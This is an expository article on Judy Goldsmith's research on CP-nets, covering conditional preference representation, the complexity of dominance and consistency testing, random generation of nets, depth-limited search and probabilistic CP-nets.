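# Judy Goldsmith's work on CP-nets and the complexity of preference reasoning

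## How a CP-net records conditional preferences

Judy Goldsmith is a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky. She trained as a mathematician and started out in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. According to the University of Kentucky's *Bio*, she has been active in artificial intelligence since 1996. She studies how a program can store a person's preferences when one depends on another, and how hard it is to draw conclusions from them.

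Much of that work uses the conditional preference network, or CP-net. Boutilier, Brafman, Hoos and Poole proposed the idea in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (1999), and Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues worked out the formal theory in detail in *CP-nets* (2004). They had in mind product configuration, recommender systems and medical decision aids, where most users don't have the patience to score every option but can easily say that they like white wine with fish soup.

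### Why a program cannot store the whole ranking

The variables of a CP-net are the features on which options differ, and an outcome is an option with a value for every variable. Twenty yes/no features give 2^20 (1,048,576) outcomes, so comparing every pair would take about 550 billion comparisons.

An older solution is to give each feature a weight and add the weights. This is compact, but it requires numbers, and in its simplest form it cannot represent a preference over one feature that reverses when another feature changes.

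A CP-net records how preferences depend on one another without using numbers. For each variable, the person names its parents, which are the other variables, if any, that affect her preference over its values. She then fills in a table with one rule for each combination of parent values, and each rule ranks the variable's own values in that case. A yes/no variable with three yes/no parents needs 2^3 = 8 rules, so twenty such variables with at most three parents each need at most 160. The limit on parents keeps the tables small, because each further yes/no parent doubles the number of rules. A variable with all nineteen others as parents would need 524,288 rules by itself. Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017), in *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets*, describe a small fixed bound on the number of parents as the customary assumption.

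A record this short cannot capture every possible ranking. With two yes/no variables, for example, the four outcomes allow 24 rankings, but each variable has only four possible tables, so there are only 16 CP-nets. In general, a CP-net gives a partial order, in which some pairs of outcomes may have no ranking.

### The pastry chef's pecans

Allen and colleagues explain the machinery with a pastry chef who buys pecans. There are two variables: the variety, which is Pawnee or Schley, and whether the nuts come shelled or unshelled. The chef has three rules:

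- Pawnee is better than Schley.
- If the variety is Pawnee, shelled is better than unshelled.
- If the variety is Schley, unshelled is better than shelled.

Variety has no parents and is the parent of shelling. The dependency graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable that depends on it, so here it has only one arrow, from variety to shelling.

Every rule in a CP-net applies ceteris paribus, Latin for "all other things being equal". The chef's first rule means that she prefers a Pawnee order to a Schley order that is otherwise identical. It does not mean that she prefers any Pawnee order to any Schley order, whatever the price or quality. Changing an order from Schley to Pawnee and leaving the rest alone is an improving flip, which moves one variable to a value that is better under the rule that applies and keeps all the others fixed. Because a rule holds for every setting of the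 variables it doesn't mention, one rule can permit several flips, and the chef's three rules permit four in total.

| From | To | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shelled Schley | Unshelled Schley | With Schley, unshelled is better |
| Shelled Schley | Shelled Pawnee | Pawnee is better |
| Unshelled Schley | Unshelled Pawnee | Pawnee is better |
| Unshelled Pawnee | Shelled Pawnee | With Pawnee, shelled is better |

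Three of these flips form a chain through all four outcomes, from shelled Schley, the worst, to unshelled Schley, then unshelled Pawnee, then shelled Pawnee, the best. One outcome dominates another if a chain of one or more improving flips leads from the second to the first. If the shop has only unshelled Pawnees and shelled Schleys, no single rule compares them, because they differ in both features. A program can still work out that the chef would take the Pawnees, because a chain of two improving flips leads from shelled Schley to unshelled Pawnee.

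The middle step of the long chain is a little odd because the chef prefers unshelled Pawnees to unshelled Schleys, even though she likes her Schleys unshelled and her Pawnees shelled. The step follows from the first rule, which holds whether or not the nuts are shelled. Boutilier and colleagues drew the general lesson that violating a preference over a parent is worse than violating one over its child. The chef never stated that priority. It follows from the ceteris paribus reading, and a person filling in tables may well not notice that she has committed herself to it.

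A CP-net may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. If the chef liked all pecans shelled, whatever the variety, no chain would lead from unshelled Pawnees to shelled Schleys or back, so the two would be incomparable. Incomparable pairs also occur in nets where every variable is linked to another. In an example from the 2004 paper, a person choosing dinner prefers meat to fish as the main course. She wants fish soup with meat and vegetable soup with fish, and she wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. These rules order every pair of the eight possible dinners except one. Meat with vegetable soup and white wine violates her preferences for both soup and wine, while fish with vegetable soup and red wine violates only her preference for the main course. The two dinners are incomparable because a CP-net does not specify whether violating two less important preferences is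 worse than violating one more important preference.

The 2004 paper defines preference in a CP-net using complete rankings of the outcomes. A ranking satisfies the net if it agrees with every rule, and one outcome is preferred to another if it is higher in every ranking that satisfies the net. Exactly two rankings satisfy the dinner net, and they differ only in how they order the incomparable pair. As long as the rules do not contradict one another, this definition always agrees with the one based on flips.

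### Finding the best outcome

A CP-net is acyclic if no path of arrows in its dependency graph returns to its start. The most common request is for the best outcome, which is easy to find in an acyclic net. Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi (2016) describe the method in *CP-nets*, a conference tutorial. The program orders the variables so that parents come before children, then goes down the list and assigns each variable its best value given its parents' values. For the dinner, that means meat, then fish soup, then white wine. If the kitchen has run out of meat, the program fixes the main course as fish and chooses the rest in the same way, which yields vegetable soup and red wine. One pass is enough, so the time grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

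Boutilier and colleagues explain why this always works by running the same pass over an arbitrary outcome. Take fish with fish soup and red wine. The main course changes to meat, the soup stays because it already suits the meat, and the wine changes to white. Both changes are improving flips. Each step either improves the outcome or leaves it alone, and no later step makes an earlier choice worse, because children come after their parents. Every starting point leads to the same final outcome, so that outcome dominates all the others, and an acyclic net can never have two best outcomes.

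A CP-net is consistent if no outcome dominates itself, meaning that no chain of improving flips ends where it began. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every acyclic CP-net is consistent by constructing a ranking of outcomes that obeys all its rules. They pick a variable without parents and put every outcome with its best value above every outcome with its second-best value, and so on down. Among outcomes that share a value of that variable, they do the same with the remaining variables. Every improving flip moves up this ranking, so a chain of them cannot return to its start.

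The proof needs strict preferences. Suppose the chef is indifferent between Pawnee and Schley but keeps her two rules about shelling. Shelled Pawnees are then better than unshelled Pawnees, which are as good as unshelled Schleys. Those are better than shelled Schleys, which are as good as shelled Pawnees, so shelled Pawnees would have to be better than themselves. The 2004 paper gives an abstract version of this example, and most work on CP-nets avoids the problem by ruling out indifference.

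### Dependencies that run in a circle

The definition of a rule allows two variables to be each other's parents. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a diner choosing between red and white wine and between meat and fish. The diner prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and prefers red wine if the food is meat and white wine if it is fish.

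The dependency graph has a cycle, but the net is still consistent. From meat with white wine, the diner can improve the meal by changing either the food or the wine, and the same is true of fish with red wine. From meat with red wine or fish with white, no improving flip is possible. Every chain of improving flips therefore ends after one step, so none can return to the meal where it started. The net has two best meals, which are incomparable. No acyclic net can express these preferences, because an acyclic net has only one best outcome.

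Researchers disagreed about how much this matters. Boutilier and colleagues presented a net of the same shape in 1999, but thought that people would rarely need one and suggested merging the variables on the cycle into one. By 2004 they had conceded that merging takes more space and that some cyclic preferences are natural. For instance, the best way to display one item on a web page may depend on how its neighbours are displayed, and vice versa. They still considered cyclic nets rare in practice, arguing that a cycle makes all its variables equally important, and they confined their algorithms to acyclic nets.

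Goldsmith and colleagues argued instead that acyclic nets are too weak for human preferences even in some simple domains. The diner example supports this. Merging wine and food gives one variable with four values, and the standard definition requires its table to rank all four. The diner would then have to rank meat with red wine against fish with white, a choice the original rules left open. Merging also brings back the growth that CP-nets are meant to avoid, since ten yes/no variables on a cycle would become one variable with 1,024 values. None of this shows that people commonly have cyclic preferences, which neither group tested in these papers.

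Cycles bring a danger with them, though. The 2008 paper also has a net with two yes/no variables, x and y, and these four rules:

- If x is true, y is better true.
- If x is false, y is better false.
- If y is true, x is better false.
- If y is false, x is better true.

In other words, y should match x, but x should differ from y. If both start true, x flips to false under the third rule, and then y flips to false under the second. The fourth rule then makes x true again, and the first makes y true again, restoring the original outcome. Each of the four outcomes therefore dominates all of them, including itself.

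This net has the same arrows as the diner's net, from each variable to the other, but one of its two tables is reversed. The consistency of a cyclic net therefore can't be determined from the dependency graph alone. Checking the tables one at a time isn't enough either, because each table in this net is complete and free of contradiction. The inconsistency appears only when flips from different tables form a loop. With two variables the loop is easy to trace by hand, but with twenty it may lie anywhere among about a million outcomes.

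### P, NP, coNP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists describe how hard such a search is by sorting yes/no questions into classes, based on how the time or memory needed to answer them grows with the length of the input. They treat growth as manageable if it is polynomial, meaning bounded by a fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube.

P is the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of questions where every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time, though the proof may be hard to find. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, compare NP to Sudoku, where solving the puzzle can be painstaking but checking a finished grid takes seconds. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of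 finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying all the groups.

The class coNP is defined like NP, except that every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", has a proof that is quick to check. The question "Is this network free of any such group of friends?" is in coNP because a single such group proves that the answer is "no".

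PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. In a CP-net with twenty yes/no variables, a chain of flips might in principle pass through a large share of the million outcomes, but a program that follows the chain needs to remember only the current outcome, which is twenty yes/no values.

Every problem in P is also in NP and coNP, and every problem in either of those is in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in it at 96%. Nobody has proved that P is smaller than PSPACE either, but that is more likely to be true, because P and PSPACE could differ even if P and NP were the same.

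A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a program can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time. The second condition alone makes a problem "hard" for the class. A fast method for one complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class. Finding the best outcome of an acyclic CP-net is in P, because the single pass takes polynomial time. For nets that may contain cycles, Goldsmith and her co-authors proved that testing dominance and consistency are both PSPACE-complete.

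## How hard it is to compare two options or check for contradictions

Before 2005, researchers had worked out the difficulty of dominance testing only for some acyclic nets, mostly ones with yes/no variables. In those nets, the difficulty depends on the number of directed paths in the dependency graph.

### Acyclic nets

In an acyclic net with yes/no variables, a variable without parents can flip at most once in a chain, because its table always ranks the same value first. Any other variable can flip back only after one of its parents has changed, so it can flip at most one more time than its parents' combined total. If twenty variables form a single line, each the parent of the next, the first can flip at most once, the second twice and so on, which limits a chain to 210 flips. If every variable has all the earlier ones as parents, the limit doubles from each variable to the next. The limit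 for the whole chain is then 1,048,575 flips, enough to pass through every outcome.

Boutilier and colleagues proved in 2004 that dominance testing can be done in quadratic time if the dependency graph is a tree, in which each variable has at most one parent. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) cut this to linear time, which is possible because a program can decide whether a chain exists without writing it out. Dominance testing also takes polynomial time for a polytree, where a variable may have several parents but the graph has no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows.

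Boutilier and colleagues showed that dominance testing is NP-complete under a slightly looser condition, that there is at most one directed path between any two variables. This condition allows loops that appear only when the direction of the arrows is ignored. For example, if A and B are both parents of C and D, there is a loop from A to C to B to D and back to A. The problem is NP-complete even with at most six parents per variable, a limit that Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018) lowered to three in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*.

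Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Given a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies all of them. For each letter, the net has a "true" switch and a "false" switch, and each can flip only once. Both must flip to reach the target outcome, but the order matters. While only the "true" switch for p has flipped, the net allows flips that mark clauses containing "p" as satisfied. While only the "false" switch has flipped, it allows flips that mark clauses containing "not p". After both have flipped, that letter can satisfy no more clauses. Every clause is marked in the target, so the target dominates the starting outcome exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

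Dominance testing is in NP whenever the shortest chain has polynomial length, because a program can then quickly check the chain as a proof. This holds for acyclic nets with yes/no variables if the number of paths between any two variables grows only polynomially. In 2004 it was an open question whether dominance testing is in NP for all acyclic nets with yes/no variables. Lukasiewicz and Malizia still listed it as open in 2018, along with the complexity for variables with more than two values.

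### The two theorems

Goldsmith and colleagues first presented their PSPACE-completeness proofs for dominance and consistency, which cover nets with cycles, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2005. The 2008 journal version added results on incomparability and on several notions of a best outcome. Dominance testing stays PSPACE-complete even when the net is guaranteed to be consistent, so the difficulty doesn't come from contradictory preferences. The proofs use yes/no variables, but the theorems also hold for variables with more values.

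Each theorem has two halves, and the easier one is showing that the problem is in PSPACE. Following a chain takes little memory, so the only difficulty is finding one. A program able to guess could find a chain by guessing each improving flip and checking it against the rules until it reached the target. Real programs cannot guess, but by a classical theorem, any problem a guessing program can solve in polynomial memory is also in PSPACE.

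To check consistency, the program guesses a starting outcome, keeps a copy of it and looks for a chain that returns to it. This detects inconsistency, but it shows that checking consistency is in PSPACE too, because swapping the "yes" and "no" answers never takes a problem out of the class.

### From planning to preferences

The harder half is showing that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into a question about a CP-net. Goldsmith and colleagues start from STRIPS, a classic format for AI planning problems. A STRIPS problem has yes/no variables that describe a situation, a starting state, a goal state and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and effects, which it makes true. For example, if a door is open and a robot is outside, the action "slam" puts the robot inside and shuts the door. Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether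 any sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal is PSPACE-complete.

Boutilier and colleagues had already translated dominance questions into planning problems in 1999. A hardness proof requires translating planning problems into dominance questions, which is more difficult because CP-nets are more restrictive. A planning action can change several variables at once, while a flip in a CP-net changes only one. CP-nets also have complete preference tables, and a set of actions has nothing equivalent.

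A planning problem can contain loops, such as a robot opening and shutting a door forever, but a loop like that in a CP-net would be an inconsistency. To rule out loops, Goldsmith and colleagues add n variables to a planning problem that already has n, and use the new ones as the binary digits of a counter. Every action also adds one to the counter, and no action can run once it reaches 2^n − 1. The counter never goes down, so no state can recur.

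This does not remove any solutions. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it needs at most 2^n − 1 actions, and extra actions that only advance the counter can use up any remaining steps. Adding one to a binary number can change several digits, as when 0111 becomes 1000, so each original action needs n versions, one for each digit that might change from 0 to 1. The size of the problem increases polynomially, as the proof requires. For example, a problem with 20 variables and 50 actions becomes one with 40 variables and 1,020 actions.

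**One change at a time.** The next step splits each action into actions with a single effect. Leaving the counter aside, "slam" has two effects. The new version has an extra variable that records whether a slam is in progress, and five actions replace the original:

- Two actions can start the slam, one if the robot is not yet inside and the other if the door is not yet shut.
- One action moves the robot inside, and one shuts the door.
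- The last action ends the slam once both effects are true.

No other action can start while a slam is in progress. A slam can start only if at least one of its effects is missing. Otherwise, a slam that changed nothing could keep starting and ending forever, which would bring back the loops.

A planning action that requires "a and not b" and makes b true becomes the preference rule "given a, b is better than not b". For example, if the robot is outside and can enter when the door is open, the rule is that inside is better than outside when the door is open. Each action that changes the state corresponds to an improving flip, and each plan to a chain of these flips, so the goal dominates the start exactly when a plan exists.

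**Completing the tables.** These rules leave gaps. The robot's rule, for instance, doesn't rank inside and outside when the door is shut. Filling the gaps arbitrarily would allow flips that match no action, so Goldsmith and colleagues instead give each variable x a twin, y, and use these tables:

- The better value of x is always the current value of y.
- If every other pair of twins matches and an old rule ranks the values of x, the better value of y is the one that the old rule prefers.
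- In all other cases, the better value of y is the current value of x.

Each flip in the old net becomes two flips in the new one. First y changes, and then x changes to match it. After y changes, changing x is the only improving flip available. The new tables are complete, and one fully matched outcome dominates another exactly when the same was true in the old net.

The result for consistency starts with a planning problem whose actions cannot loop and adds an action that leads from the goal back to the start. The enlarged set of actions can loop exactly when there is a plan from the start to the goal, so deciding whether a set of actions can loop is PSPACE-complete too. The same translation turns a loop of actions into a chain of improving flips from an outcome back to itself, and creates no other such chains.

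### Which questions are cheap

Some questions about the best outcome are much easier than dominance. The table combines results from Goldsmith and colleagues, Boutilier and colleagues, Lukasiewicz and Malizia, and *Hard and soft constraints for reasoning about qualitative conditional preferences* by Domshlak, Prestwich and colleagues (2006). The last column is for nets with yes/no variables.

| Question | Any CP-net | Consistent CP-nets | Acyclic CP-nets |
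|---|---|---|---|
| Is this outcome non-dominated? | P | P | P |
| Does a non-dominated outcome exist? | NP-complete | Always yes | Always yes |
| Does this outcome dominate that one? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard |
| Are these two outcomes incomparable? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | coNP-hard |
| Do these two different outcomes dominate each other? | PSPACE-complete | Always no | Always no |
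| Does this outcome dominate all others? | PSPACE-complete | In coNP | P |
| Does any outcome dominate all others? | PSPACE-complete | In coNP | Always yes |
| Is the net consistent? | PSPACE-complete | Always yes | Always yes |

Checking that an outcome is non-dominated is fast because any chain of improvements has to begin with a single flip. A program looks up each variable's rule and checks whether a better value is available, which takes twenty checks for twenty variables. Deciding whether a non-dominated outcome exists is in NP, since the outcome itself is a proof that can be checked quickly. Domshlak and colleagues proved that the question is NP-complete, using sets of rules that may leave gaps in the tables.

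They also showed how to find a non-dominated outcome with ordinary constraint-solving software. Each rule becomes a constraint that requires the variable to have its best value if the condition holds. The outcomes that satisfy all the constraints are exactly the non-dominated ones. This works even if the preferences contain a loop elsewhere. Domshlak and colleagues argued that a shop's configuration software can often ignore such loops, because customers don't want to answer a long series of questions to remove them and a non-dominated product is still a sensible recommendation.

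In a consistent net, checking whether an outcome dominates all others is easier than checking whether it dominates one particular outcome. Chains of improving flips cannot go on forever, so each can be extended until it reaches a non-dominated outcome. If only one outcome is non-dominated, it therefore dominates all the rest. A non-dominated outcome other than the given one is a short proof that the given outcome does not dominate all others, so the problem is in coNP.

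Sorting a list of products is also easier than comparing them fully. The list only has to avoid putting a product below one that it dominates. For an acyclic net, a program can go through the variables with parents before children, find the first one on which two products differ, and put the product with the better value first. The two products agree on that variable's parents, so a single rule determines which value is better. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) lists this kind of sorting as polynomial for acyclic nets. But the list also orders incomparable products, and a customer can't tell which parts of the order reflect her preferences.

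### Choosing when some options are unavailable

Dominance tests are harder to avoid when constraints rule out combinations of values rather than a single value such as meat. In the shop that has only unshelled Pawnees and shelled Schleys, the only chain that proves the chef's preference for the Pawnees goes through unshelled Schleys, which the shop doesn't have. Checking single flips between available options would miss her preference.

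In the usual definition, the best available options are those that no other available option dominates, though the chain that proves dominance may pass through unavailable outcomes. Goldsmith and colleagues noted that checking whether an option is best in this sense is PSPACE-complete. As in the pecan example, two available options are enough to make the problem hard, because the question is then whether one dominates the other.

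Prestwich, Rossi, Venable and Walsh proposed a different definition in 2005, in which chains may not leave the set of available options. A program then has to check only single flips to other available options, so it needs no dominance tests. However, this definition ignores some preferences that the chef's rules imply, including her preference for the Pawnees over the shelled Schleys, so the shelled Schleys also count as a best option.

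### Limits of the theorems and later work

PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case. The proofs use nets built to encode counters and plans, so they don't show that real customers' preferences are this hard to process. Goldsmith and colleagues suggested that planning software, especially software for actions with one effect, could help with CP-nets because planning is so similar to reasoning about them.

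The theorems also depend on how the net is written down. In the net with twins, each y has every other variable as a parent. With 20 variables before the doubling, each y has 39 parents, and a table with a row for every case would have 2^39 rows, or about 550 billion. The net stays small only because a rule's condition can be any logical formula, such as "all the other pairs match". With such formulas, even deciding whether a set of rules gives complete tables without direct contradictions is coNP-complete. The theorems therefore do not establish PSPACE-hardness for the nets that most researchers assume, which have explicit tables and few parents.

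Goldsmith and colleagues said so themselves, and their 2008 paper left four questions open:

- Are dominance and consistency still PSPACE-complete if there is a fixed limit on the number of parents?
- Are they still PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in conjunctive form, where each condition is just a list of values joined by "and"?
- How hard is it to decide whether a CP-net ranks every pair of outcomes?
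- For consistent nets, are the two questions about an outcome that dominates all others coNP-complete? The paper conjectured that they are.

Later work has answered the first question only in part. The three-parent result of Lukasiewicz and Malizia shows that dominance testing remains at least NP-hard when the number of parents is limited, but does not show PSPACE-hardness. Kronegger, Lackner and colleagues (2014), in *A Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Generalized CP-Nets*, studied nets whose tables may have gaps. The diameter of a net is the largest number of flips needed to get from one outcome to another when a chain connects them. If the diameter is at most polynomial in the number of variables, dominance testing is NP-complete. It stays NP-hard even if each condition mentions at most two variables and each variable has at most four rules, and so at most eight parents.

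Kronegger and colleagues also found combinations of limits that make dominance testing manageable. Suppose the diameter is 5 and each condition mentions at most two variables. Then no outcome has more than 15 improving flips, and a search five flips deep follows at most 15^5 (759,375) sequences, however many variables the net has. A small diameter alone probably isn't enough for such a guarantee, and limits on the rules alone leave the problem NP-hard. They left consistency for later because it requires checking every outcome for a loop, while dominance involves only two given outcomes.

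Fargier and Mengin's 2021 overview still listed dominance for CP-nets with explicit tables only as NP-hard and gave no complexity class for consistency. Such tables are automatically in conjunctive form, so the overview also leaves the second question open. It does not cover whether a net ranks every pair, and it reports no proof of the coNP conjecture. *An extended knowledge compilation map* (Fargier, Mengel and Mengin, 2024) added operations such as fixing or eliminating a variable and extended the comparison to languages that express preferences with numbers.

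## Comparing options with limited search and uncertain preferences

A shop's software can't keep a customer waiting while it searches a million outcomes for a chain of flips. It can start with a much faster test, the ordering query, which checks whether a CP-net allows one outcome to be ranked above another. Boutilier and colleagues showed that for any two outcomes of an acyclic net, a program can confirm that the net allows at least one of the two orders, in time proportional to the number of variables.

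### What an ordering query rules out

The program looks for a variable on which the two outcomes differ but whose ancestors (its parents, their parents and so on) all have the same values in both, as it does when sorting a list of products. If outcome A has the better value of that variable, B cannot dominate A. A variable can return to an old value only after one of its parents has changed, so the ancestors stay fixed throughout any chain from A to B. The same preference rule then applies to the variable at every step, so its value can only improve, and the chain can't end at B's worse value.

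One of the two incomparable dinners has meat and the other has fish. The main course has no ancestors and meat is better, so the test shows that the fish dinner cannot dominate the meat dinner. It does not show whether the meat dinner dominates the fish dinner.

Sometimes the test rules out both directions. If the chef preferred every variety shelled, neither variable would have ancestors. Unshelled Pawnees would have the better variety and shelled Schleys the better shelling, so a program could tell without a search that the two are incomparable. When the test rules out only one direction, a program still needs a search to distinguish dominance from incomparability.

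### Random CP-nets for experiments

The time such a search takes depends on the typical length of the chains. Goldsmith and her co-authors had no collection of real people's CP-nets to measure, so they used random ones, which are surprisingly hard to generate well.

A naive program to generate random CP-nets adds arrows at random, without creating cycles, and then fills in each rule by a coin flip. With two yes/no variables, it adds an arrow half the time. In half of those cases the child's two rules are the same and the arrow has no effect, so only a quarter of the nets contain a real dependency. But there are twelve acyclic CP-nets on two variables, four without an arrow and eight with one, so an unbiased sample would contain a dependency two thirds of the time.

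The bias gets worse with more variables. With five, the naive program generates a single line of variables as often as a star in which four variables are all parents of the fifth. There are 3,840 CP-nets of the first kind and more than five million of the second, because the table for a variable with four parents can be filled in so many ways. An average over such a sample is weak evidence about CP-nets in general. According to Allen and colleagues, most earlier studies didn't explain how they generated their nets, and a 2013 learning experiment by Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith used a method with a large bias.

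In *Generating CP-Nets Uniformly at Random*, Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues (2016) presented a program that generates every acyclic CP-net with equal probability. It builds a net one set of parents at a time, choosing each set with probability proportional to the number of complete nets it could lead to. With two yes/no variables, eight of the twelve possible nets have an arrow, so the program would add one two-thirds of the time. It then draws a preference table at random, and draws again if one of the parents has no effect. Generating 100 nets with 50 yes/no variables and at most four parents per variable took about six seconds on a laptop.

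### How long the shortest proofs are

The flipping length is the number of flips in the shortest chain that proves dominance. It is at least the Hamming distance, the number of variables on which the two outcomes differ. With yes/no variables, each flip moves the outcome one step closer to the target or one step further away, so any extra flips come in pairs.

Allen and colleagues generated every acyclic CP-net with up to four yes/no variables and measured the flipping length between all pairs of outcomes. There are 481,776 nets with four variables, each with 16 outcomes, which makes 123,334,656 comparisons, counting both directions and each outcome paired with itself. The table shows percentages calculated from the counts for these nets.

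| Hamming distance | Pairs where one outcome dominates | Proofs with no extra flips | Two extra flips | Four extra flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 81.5% | 95.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 76.0% | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 74.1% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Listing every net is impractical beyond four variables, since there are more than 157 billion acyclic nets with five. For larger nets, the team sampled 72,000 comparisons. These nets had 10 to 15 yes/no variables and a limit of one to four parents per variable, and the Hamming distances were small, medium or as large as possible. The average flipping length was only slightly above the Hamming distance, and it tended to fall as the limit on parents rose. Smaller tests with three-valued variables gave similar results.

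The longest proofs came from nets whose variables form a single line. For 1 to 12 variables, the maximum flipping lengths in such nets were 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 16, 20, 25, 30, 36 and 42. These numbers fit the formula ⌊(n+1)²/4⌋, where n is the number of variables and the brackets mean rounding down. No acyclic net with yes/no variables and complete tables exceeded the formula's value in the experiments, and Allen and colleagues conjectured that none does. For 20 variables, the limit would be 110 flips.

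A polynomial maximum proof length would put dominance testing for these nets in NP. A short average length is not enough, because NP requires a short proof for every "yes" answer. Only about one in 41 million acyclic nets with five yes/no variables is a single line, so an unrestricted random sample would almost certainly miss the nets with the longest known proofs.

As worded, the conjecture also conflicts with an older result, cited by Boutilier and colleagues. Domshlak proved in 2002 that acyclic nets with yes/no variables may need exponentially long chains if the number of parents is unlimited. The tables in such nets can be exponentially large too, so this does not show that the chains are long compared with the input. The result also leaves open the case that matters most in practice, where each variable has at most a fixed number of parents. Nobody seems to have published a proof or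 refutation of the conjecture for that case.

### Stopping the search early

Allen and colleagues proposed depth-limited dominance testing, which looks only for chains of up to k flips. The program first tries a length equal to the Hamming distance. For yes/no variables, it then increases the length by two flips at a time. At each length, it calls one of two solvers.

One solver adapts DT*, an algorithm that Li, Vo and Kowalczyk published in 2011. It keeps a queue of outcomes it has reached and explores the most promising ones first, using a score based partly on their Hamming distance from the target. If it runs out of outcomes without hitting the length limit, no chain of any length exists and the answer is "no". If the limit cut off part of the search, the answer is "unknown".

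The other solver, DT-SAT, turns the search into a logical formula with variables for the outcome after each flip and for the flip made at each step. The formula's clauses fix the first and last outcomes, allow exactly one flip per step and forbid any flip that the rules don't permit. A standard satisfiability solver then looks for a solution, which would give the chain of flips. If there is none, that rules out only chains of the chosen length, so DT-SAT can answer "yes" or "unknown" but not "no".

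When a two-flip search fails and returns "unknown," the chance that dominance still holds depends partly on how many comparisons have no proof at all. For four-variable outcomes at a Hamming distance of two, 95% of the shortest dominance proofs have two flips, so the search misses 5% of the cases where dominance holds. The counts of Allen and colleagues imply that a longer chain exists after 3.3% of the failed searches if the program tries every pair in both directions.

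Running the ordering query first raises this figure, because the query eliminates at least half of the comparisons, all of which would have failed anyway. A longer chain then exists after at least 17.8% of the remaining failures. A system that stops at two flips would therefore be wrong fairly often if it told the customer that the net doesn't rank the two products. Even a definite "no" means only that the first outcome does not dominate the second. The second may dominate the first, or the two may be incomparable.

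Other methods are meant to shrink the search while keeping the answers exact. Laing's doctoral thesis, *Conditional Preference Networks* (2020), develops rank pruning, which she had published with Thwaites and Gosling in 2019. Rank pruning gives every outcome a number that is higher than the number of any outcome it dominates. Improving flips only raise the number, so a search can abandon any outcome whose number is already too high to lead to the target. Laing also simplified nets before the search by removing variables that cannot affect the answer and splitting the rest into separate parts. In her experiments, both techniques beat earlier methods, and they can be combined.

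*Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) describes a divide-and-conquer algorithm that breaks a comparison in an acyclic net into comparisons in smaller nets. For some comparisons, the algorithm can answer "no" after a single check. None of these methods removes the worst-case difficulty, but unlike a depth limit, they don't miss long chains.

### Errors along a chain

Allen and colleagues also limited the search because long proofs may be unreliable. A person may fill in a table carelessly, or a program may learn a rule incorrectly. If each rule is wrong with probability ε and every flip relies on a different rule, a chain of ℓ flips is sound with probability (1 − ε)^ℓ. The longest chain with at least a 50% chance of being sound has 13 flips when ε is 5%, 68 when it is 1%, and 692 when it is 0.1%.

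The formula exaggerates the problem for the longest chains, because they use the same rules repeatedly. A line of twelve yes/no variables has only 23 rules, one for the first variable and two for each of the others. Even a chain of 42 flips is sound if all 23 rules are right, which has a probability of about 31% at 5% noise, compared with the formula's 12%. A conclusion can also be true despite a wrong rule, since another chain may support it, and the authors note that they consider only one chain at a time. The argument is still a reason to trust short proofs more than long ones. The authors suggested using data to choose the depth limit for each application.

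### Rules with probabilities

A depth limit treats all rules as equally doubtful. A probabilistic CP-net, or PCP-net, instead gives a probability for each possible ranking in each row of a table. Cornelio, Goldsmith, Mattei, Rossi and Venable introduced PCP-nets in 2013, as did Bigot, Fargier, Mengin and Zanuttini.

Suppose the pastry chef's preferences are uncertain:

- Pawnee is better than Schley with probability 0.6.
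- With Pawnee, shelled is better than unshelled with probability 0.55.
- With Schley, unshelled is better than shelled with probability 0.9.

The probabilities might describe a chef's changing preferences, a program's incomplete information about what she wants, or disagreement among a group of chefs. Cornelio, Goldsmith and colleagues show in *Reasoning with PCP-Nets* (2021) that the same mathematics works for all three. Choosing one ranking from each row gives an ordinary CP-net, whose probability is the product of the chosen rankings' probabilities because the model treats the rows as independent.

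The most probable CP-net takes the likelier ranking in every row. It matches the chef's original rules and has a probability of 0.6 × 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.297. Its best outcome is shelled Pawnees, but the chance that these are the chef's favourite is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, while for unshelled Schleys it is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. To maximize the chance of recommending her favourite, a program should therefore choose unshelled Schleys, even though she probably prefers Pawnees. If she does prefer Pawnees, the chance that she wants them shelled is only 0.55.

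Finding the most probable CP-net is easy because each row can be chosen separately. To find the most probable favourite, Cornelio and colleagues convert the PCP-net into a Bayesian network, a standard model of how random variables depend on one another, and find its most probable combination of values. This is hard in general but takes polynomial time for polytrees whose nodes have a limited number of parents.

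### Estimating the probability of dominance

In a PCP-net, the answer to a dominance question is the total probability of the CP-nets in which one outcome dominates the other. For unshelled Pawnees to dominate shelled Schleys, the chef must prefer Pawnees and must prefer unshelled nuts for at least one of the two varieties, because the shelling can change before or after the variety does. The probability is 0.6 × (1 − 0.55 × 0.1) = 0.567.

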